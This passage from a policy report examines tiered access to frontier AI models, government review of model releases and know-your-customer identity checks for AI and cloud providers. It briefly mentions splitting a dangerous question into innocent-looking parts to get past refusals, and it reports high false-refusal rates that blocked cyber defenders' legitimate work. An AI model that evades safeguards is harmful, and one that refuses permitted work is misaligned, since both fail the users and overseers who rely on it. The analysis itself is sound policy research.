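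OpenAI complied with the request but said that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The company did not think the model had crossed OpenAI's own threshold for critical risk. The delay was short, as the government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

### The dispute over trusted partners

Officials reportedly finished the review framework in early August but did not publish it. Membership of the trusted-partner programme quickly became valuable because it gives a company the best models before its competitors can buy them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the framework, and whether it stopped developers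 from sharing models with other governments.

Critics doubt that the review is really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a licensing system in practice. Just Security points out that the government could not lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress. A developer could in theory refuse the review, but after what happened to Anthropic in June it might expect the government to retaliate.

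Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Without published criteria, a rejected company can't tell whether officials applied the same standard to its rivals. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner imagines the government giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, criticised the GPT-5.6 release as lacking any law, process or oversight.

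Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review such decisions.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also accepts the case for tiers but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do. It contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, whose published rules let regulators demand access to models. But a fully public hacking test might help developers train their models to pass it, or show attackers what the government fears most. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the rules for choosing partners.

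NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive and argues that any workable system of mandatory review would need to be built on a government test for dangerous abilities. The December results support this because they show how much abilities can change from one model to the next, but testing a model can't show which customers to trust.

The companies' own programmes raise some of the same concerns. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, which gives them a chance to supply a missing document but is not an independent appeal. Small defenders are less likely to get access because neither company accepts individual applications for its more permissive tiers, and a new testing firm may lack the track record Anthropic asks for. In early December, Red Team reviews were also taking longer than the two-week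 target because of high demand.

### Should tiers follow the model or the answer?

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to design tiers, linking each category of answer to a credential. For example, anyone could ask about basic biology, but a moderately risky laboratory method would require proof of identity, and the most sensitive questions about viruses a biosafety certificate. A classifier would identify the category of the model's answer and check whether the user had the right credential.

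Wybitul's scheme could stop people from splitting a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones. A model might answer each part today, but under the scheme it would refuse the sensitive parts unless the user had the credential. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of all queries. But the burden would be uneven, since a virologist might need a certificate for most of a day's work, and researchers in some countries may have no way to get one. The system would also link people's questions to their real identities.

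Wybitul argues that developers could start tiered access with requests they already refuse, so that honest users would gain something and safety need not suffer. Avoiding a loss of safety depends on very good vetting. Suppose 10,000 specialists and ten misusers all want help that a developer currently refuses to everyone, and vetting admits 9,000 of the specialists and one misuser. If the help is worth $1,000 to each admitted specialist, the new tier creates $9 million of value, but it does more harm than good if the misuser causes more than $9 million of extra damage. A tier for ordinary security work could easily do more good than harm, but one for advanced work on pandemic viruses might not.

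Toh and Jain would assign a tier to the whole system instead. Learning systems would be open to everyone, users of research systems would have to provide more identification as the systems became more capable, and only vetted organisations could use the most advanced systems, and only for vetted purposes. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier indicated by any of these ratings, so a developer couldn't get a powerful system into the open tier by calling it educational.

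Toh and Jain's approach is simpler to enforce and doesn't depend on a classifier recognising every dangerous answer, but it restricts much more harmless use. An accountant who wants the best model for a spreadsheet would need vetting because the same model can hack a network. Fable avoids this by offering a very capable model to the public and blocking only certain kinds of help. Toh and Jain's approach makes more sense when a developer can't block dangerous answers reliably, or when it plans to publish the weights, after which it couldn't block anything.

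### What the companies have published

OpenAI's figures show that vetted users get more help, but they don't measure whether the right people get it. The company chose the requests used to calculate the 95 percent completion rate. It has also reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the default tier has become harder to abuse, but the test doesn't measure how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

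There is some evidence that the models help defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, which Google then fixed. The security company SpecterOps told OpenAI that the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. But OpenAI's staff didn't need a customer programme to find the Chrome flaw, and companies rarely publish unfavourable testimonials.

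False refusals are a problem, but nobody outside the companies can say how large. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates. OpenAI expected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted, and Anthropic warns approved customers that its safeguards may still block permitted tasks.

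Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, how often it refuses harmless requests from approved users, or how many approved accounts it has caught misusing a model. A low number of caught accounts would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the vetting works or that the monitoring misses misuse. Outside investigators could learn more by applying with invented companies, as GAO did to test the controls on radioactive material.

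## Know-your-customer rules for AI

Before a developer can give some customers more access than others, it has to find out who they are. Banks have had to do this for decades, and most proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in AI borrow from banking.

### The five parts of KYC

Suppose a small import company wants to open a bank account. The bank checks the company's registration and the identities of its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. It compares their names with lists of people and companies it may not serve. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) notes that the law strictly forbids banks to do business with anyone on these lists. The bank also judges how risky the customer is, and asks more questions if, say, the company handles a lot of cash. Once the account is open, the bank watches for changes, such as sudden payments to a country where the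 company has no business. If it suspects a crime, it reports the customer to the government.

An AI company that only asks for a passport has completed just the identification part of a know-your-customer check. A passport doesn't show what the customer intends to do. The company can better judge intent by asking what the customer wants to do and then monitoring whether their behaviour fits the answer.

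### Costs and results in banking

American banks' know-your-customer duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the PATRIOT Act of 2001. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that regulators did not enforce the 1970 law's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

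Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers split larger sums into several deposits, a practice called structuring. Congress later made structuring a crime in itself.

The system is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it covers much more than identity checks.

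The visible results are small by comparison. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 banks. Their systems produced about 16 million alerts in a year, and the banks filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity from them. At the median bank that kept track, about 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up enquiry from law enforcement.

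These figures probably understate the benefit, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, and nobody can count the criminals the checks deterred from using banks. But nothing in the figures suggests that KYC would catch most misusers of AI. American officials have also been trying to lighten the burden. *Distance from the Truth* (2026) lists two steps from this year: officials granted relief from some customer checks in February, and in April they proposed an overhaul of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes.

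### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that verification gave OpenAI's API customers access to advanced models. Someone at the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country.

OpenAI has since widened the process. According to its *API Organization Verification*, it may verify the person, the business or both before giving access to certain products, models or programmes. A business may have to provide its registration number, official documents and a description of how it plans to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI can compare these with public records and screen the business for risk, so this process covers more of KYC than a passport check does.

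Anthropic introduced identity checks in 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see a verification request when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The company does not publish the exact triggers, perhaps because people who want to misuse Claude could then avoid them.

In June, an Anthropic spokesperson said the new policy would affect a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The policy took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's help page allows for more checks than the spokesperson described, so more people could have to show ID without a change in the published rules.

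| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to verify? | Customers who want certain products, models or programmes | Some users of certain capabilities, and some whose accounts look suspicious |
| What must a person show? | An original government photo ID, and a selfie if asked | An original government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie |
| What if the check fails? | The customer keeps their existing access, and staff cannot override the result | The user can try again, then ask staff to look at the case |

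Both companies reject scans, screenshots and digital IDs. Anthropic uses a contractor, Persona, which collects and holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system, for example during an appeal, but the company says it does not copy them or use them to train models. Anthropic sets the time limit for deleting the images but does not state it on the help page. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud detection.

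A user who passes verification can still lose the account. Anthropic's listed reasons for banning such users include repeated violations, an unsupported location and being under 18.

Some developers describe KYC only in general terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's plan to screen users "with high output needs" and cap their requests. The evaluation gave Nvidia no credit for evidence that its measures to contain dangerous models would be enough.

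### Seeing who trains large models

Other proposals cover the companies that rent out computing power. These companies could tell a government who is training a powerful new model, perhaps months before anyone can use it.

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that American computing providers should run know-your-customer checks on any customer whose computing use passes a threshold. They suggested starting at roughly the amount of computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Providers would identify the customer and its owners, ask what the computing was for, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs could include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than the best current models need.

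Providers can measure computing without looking at a customer's data, because they already bill for each chip by the hour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the calculation:

operations = peak operations per second of each chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips.

For example, a customer might rent 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the provider would have to check this customer. If the customer divided the work equally among four providers, each would see less than 0.8 × 10²⁵ and none would have to do a check.

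A customer could stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a training run among several providers, just as people split bank deposits to avoid reporting, a practice called structuring. Providers could detect this by sharing customer data, but American competition law may restrict such sharing. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Splitting the work also makes training much harder, because training is easier on chips that sit close together with fast connections.

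A provider also cannot tell from the total amount of computing what a customer is using the chips for. A company serving a finished model to millions of users may need as much computing as one training a new model. Egan and Heim think the way the chips are connected can help distinguish the two, and they propose that the provider ask the customer when it is unsure.

Some argue that rented computing is easier to control than exported chips because a provider can cut it off at any time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes making more use of this power. Providers would have to refuse large amounts of computing to unverified customers, and governments could use the same system to pause the training of new models.

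These measures would do little to stop people from misusing a finished model. Training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of customers can afford it, and they usually negotiate with a sales team, but using one can be very cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeovers of a test network cost a median of $168. Someone renting a few chips to run a downloaded model would also stay far below any training threshold. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller specialised models, including some that could help with chemical weapons.

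### The American cloud rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that pursued both aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers who may not know who their customers are, so investigators may find nobody who can identify the attackers.

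The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, as recorded in AGORA, would require cloud providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and the IP addresses they connect from. Providers would have to verify the customer's identity before opening an account and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. They would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same.

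These duties covered accounts of any size, even free trials, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. Under a separate duty, providers would report any foreign customer who used their servers to train a large model that could help with hacking.

The rule was about foreigners, but it would also have affected Americans, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. The provider would also have had to take reasonable steps to verify any customer's claim to be American.

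The department never finished the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records that the consultation closed on 29 April 2024 and lists no later step. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* mentions that President Trump repealed the October 2023 order on AI. That repeal also removed the legal basis for the training reports. The identity checks rested on a different order, which Trump signed in January 2021.

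In May 2025, as the Biden administration's broader chip rule was being abandoned, no American export control appeared to restrict renting cloud computing, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025). Know-your-customer (KYC) requirements have since returned through chip licences. The Trump administration has imposed many of the abandoned rule's KYC requirements case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips gives data centres another reason to find out who owns their customers. The House passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, but it was still in a Senate committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

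All these American measures concern foreign access to computing. They would not require OpenAI or Anthropic to identify an American who wants to use a chatbot.

### The base-rate problem

Customer checks flag mostly honest people, a weakness they share with classifiers that look for rare dangerous requests. Suppose an AI company has a million customers, of whom 100 are malicious, and a check flags 95 percent of the malicious customers and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 95 malicious customers and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged customers are malicious. If the company bans everyone flagged, it loses about 105 honest customers for each malicious one it removes.

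The result changes if the company checks only people who want a high-risk capability, such as help with attacking computer systems. Suppose 20,000 customers ask for it, including 80 of the 100 malicious ones. The same check now flags 76 malicious customers and 199 honest ones.

| Who gets checked? | Malicious customers the check flags | Malicious customers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
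|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 customers | 95% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 20,000 who want the risky capability | 95% | 76 | 199 | 28% |
| 20,000 who want the risky capability | 10% | 8 | 199 | 4% |

If a reviewer spent an hour on each flagged customer, the narrower check would take 275 hours instead of more than 10,000. The company would catch 19 fewer malicious customers, but those 19 had not asked for the dangerous capability. Under the break-even rule, the narrower check is worthwhile at a much lower level of harm because it costs less and disturbs fewer honest people.

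The last row is closer to what an ID check can do alone. Most malicious customers probably have a real passport and no relevant record, so a 95 percent detection rate is far too optimistic for such a check. A company could approach that rate only by also looking at the customer's work and past requests.

An honest customer whom the company flags may not mind a five-minute ID check or a question about their project, but would mind losing the account. The company can therefore respond to a weak signal by asking for more information, and ban customers only when it has better evidence.

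### Privacy and free speech

People tell chatbots about their health, their politics and their employers' secrets. Once a company has verified a user's identity, a leak or a government demand could connect all of that to a real name. The ID documents used for verification are also valuable to thieves, and users can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age.

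Companies can reduce the risk by checking fewer people and deleting the images right after the check. The 2024 cloud rule would instead have required companies to keep records for two years, since investigators often need them long after an attack. Using an outside contractor keeps IDs separate from conversations, but a contractor that serves many companies is a more attractive target. According to SC Media, users have also criticised Persona's data retention and its links to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

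A better arrangement might let users prove they are registered without revealing their names. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes credentials for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. A business would see that an agent had a valid registration, but only investigators could trace it to a person. A chatbot user could carry a similar credential. Someone would still have to keep a record linking each credential to a name, and users would have to trust them to reveal it only for good reason.

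Fear of exposure can change behaviour even if no leak occurs. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read terrorism-related Wikipedia articles after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. A student who has to show a passport to use a chatbot may similarly decide not to ask it how extremists recruit. This is a strong reason to let unverified users ask ordinary questions, but a weaker reason not to check the identity of someone who wants working attack software.

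### People whom the checks exclude

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents from a country the company does not support, or a mobile driving licence it will not accept. Some people fail verification for technical reasons. In *[Help] “Organization could not be verified”*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer paying $200 tried a passport, a driving licence and a national ID, and kept getting a message that the session had expired. Another user sent a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID. A reply said that a rejected organisation can become ineligible to try again.

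Two complaints don't show how common such failures are, and OpenAI has not published a failure rate. OpenAI's main safeguard is that customers who fail the check keep the access they already had. This protects people who need a chatbot for everyday tasks, but a small software company may lose business if its competitors can use a better model. People without the required documents would be helped if a university or employer could vouch for them, or if they could appeal to a human reviewer. Impostors could exploit either option, so staff would need to handle these cases carefully.

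### False identities and the cost to small firms

Some commenters on the cloud rule told the Commerce Department that it would be ineffective because skilled hackers know how to avoid identity checks. They can use a false or borrowed identity, and a shell company can hide its owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American reporting requirement would expose such owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. Resellers are another problem, because dozens of unknown people may send requests through one genuine customer's account.

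A company can make evasion harder by limiting each person to one account and looking for accounts that behave alike. It can also require resellers to identify their own customers. These measures work better against casual misusers than against government hackers, who have the money to obtain many identities.

Smaller providers worry more about the expense. Suppose a KYC system costs $500,000 a year to run, apart from the cost of each check. That is 5 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but $50 for one with 10,000. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, objected to the cloud rule in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). The rule would also have let the department order providers to restrict accounts from particular countries or people linked to hacking. According to the Bureau of Industry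 and Security, some commenters expected the threat of such orders to drive foreign customers to providers abroad.

The proposed rule was meant to limit the burden by letting providers adapt their checks to their size and risks, and by exempting those with good security practices. Egan and Heim's threshold would spare small providers almost entirely, because few of them have enough chips to train a leading model. No threshold can safely exempt small hosts from checks meant to prevent misuse, because misusers could go to the exempt hosts, just as they can look for a DNA supplier that does not screen.

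### What identity checks add

An identity check that stops few people can still make later punishment more effective. In the earlier example, a banned misuser could buy a replacement account for $50, so an even chance of getting caught meant an expected penalty of $25. If a ban applies to the person and a usable new identity costs $2,000, the expected penalty rises to $1,000. That might deter a petty fraudster. For a more serious criminal who has shown a real passport, the greater deterrent is that the police may learn their name.

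A main purpose of the cloud rule was to help trace attackers. When an attack comes from a rented server, investigators can demand the customer's records, but these are useless if the provider has only a disposable email address. A verified name gives investigators a lead. Even a false identity may help if the same document or face appears on other accounts. Identity records are much less useful against attackers in a country that will not arrest them.

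Identity checks also make bans harder to evade. After Anthropic banned the life-science platform, its operator soon returned under new identities. If each new account had required a different person's passport and a live selfie, returning would have been slower and more expensive. But an honest researcher who was banned by mistake could not escape the ban by opening another account either. A fair way to appeal therefore becomes more important as a company ties access more firmly to a person's identity.
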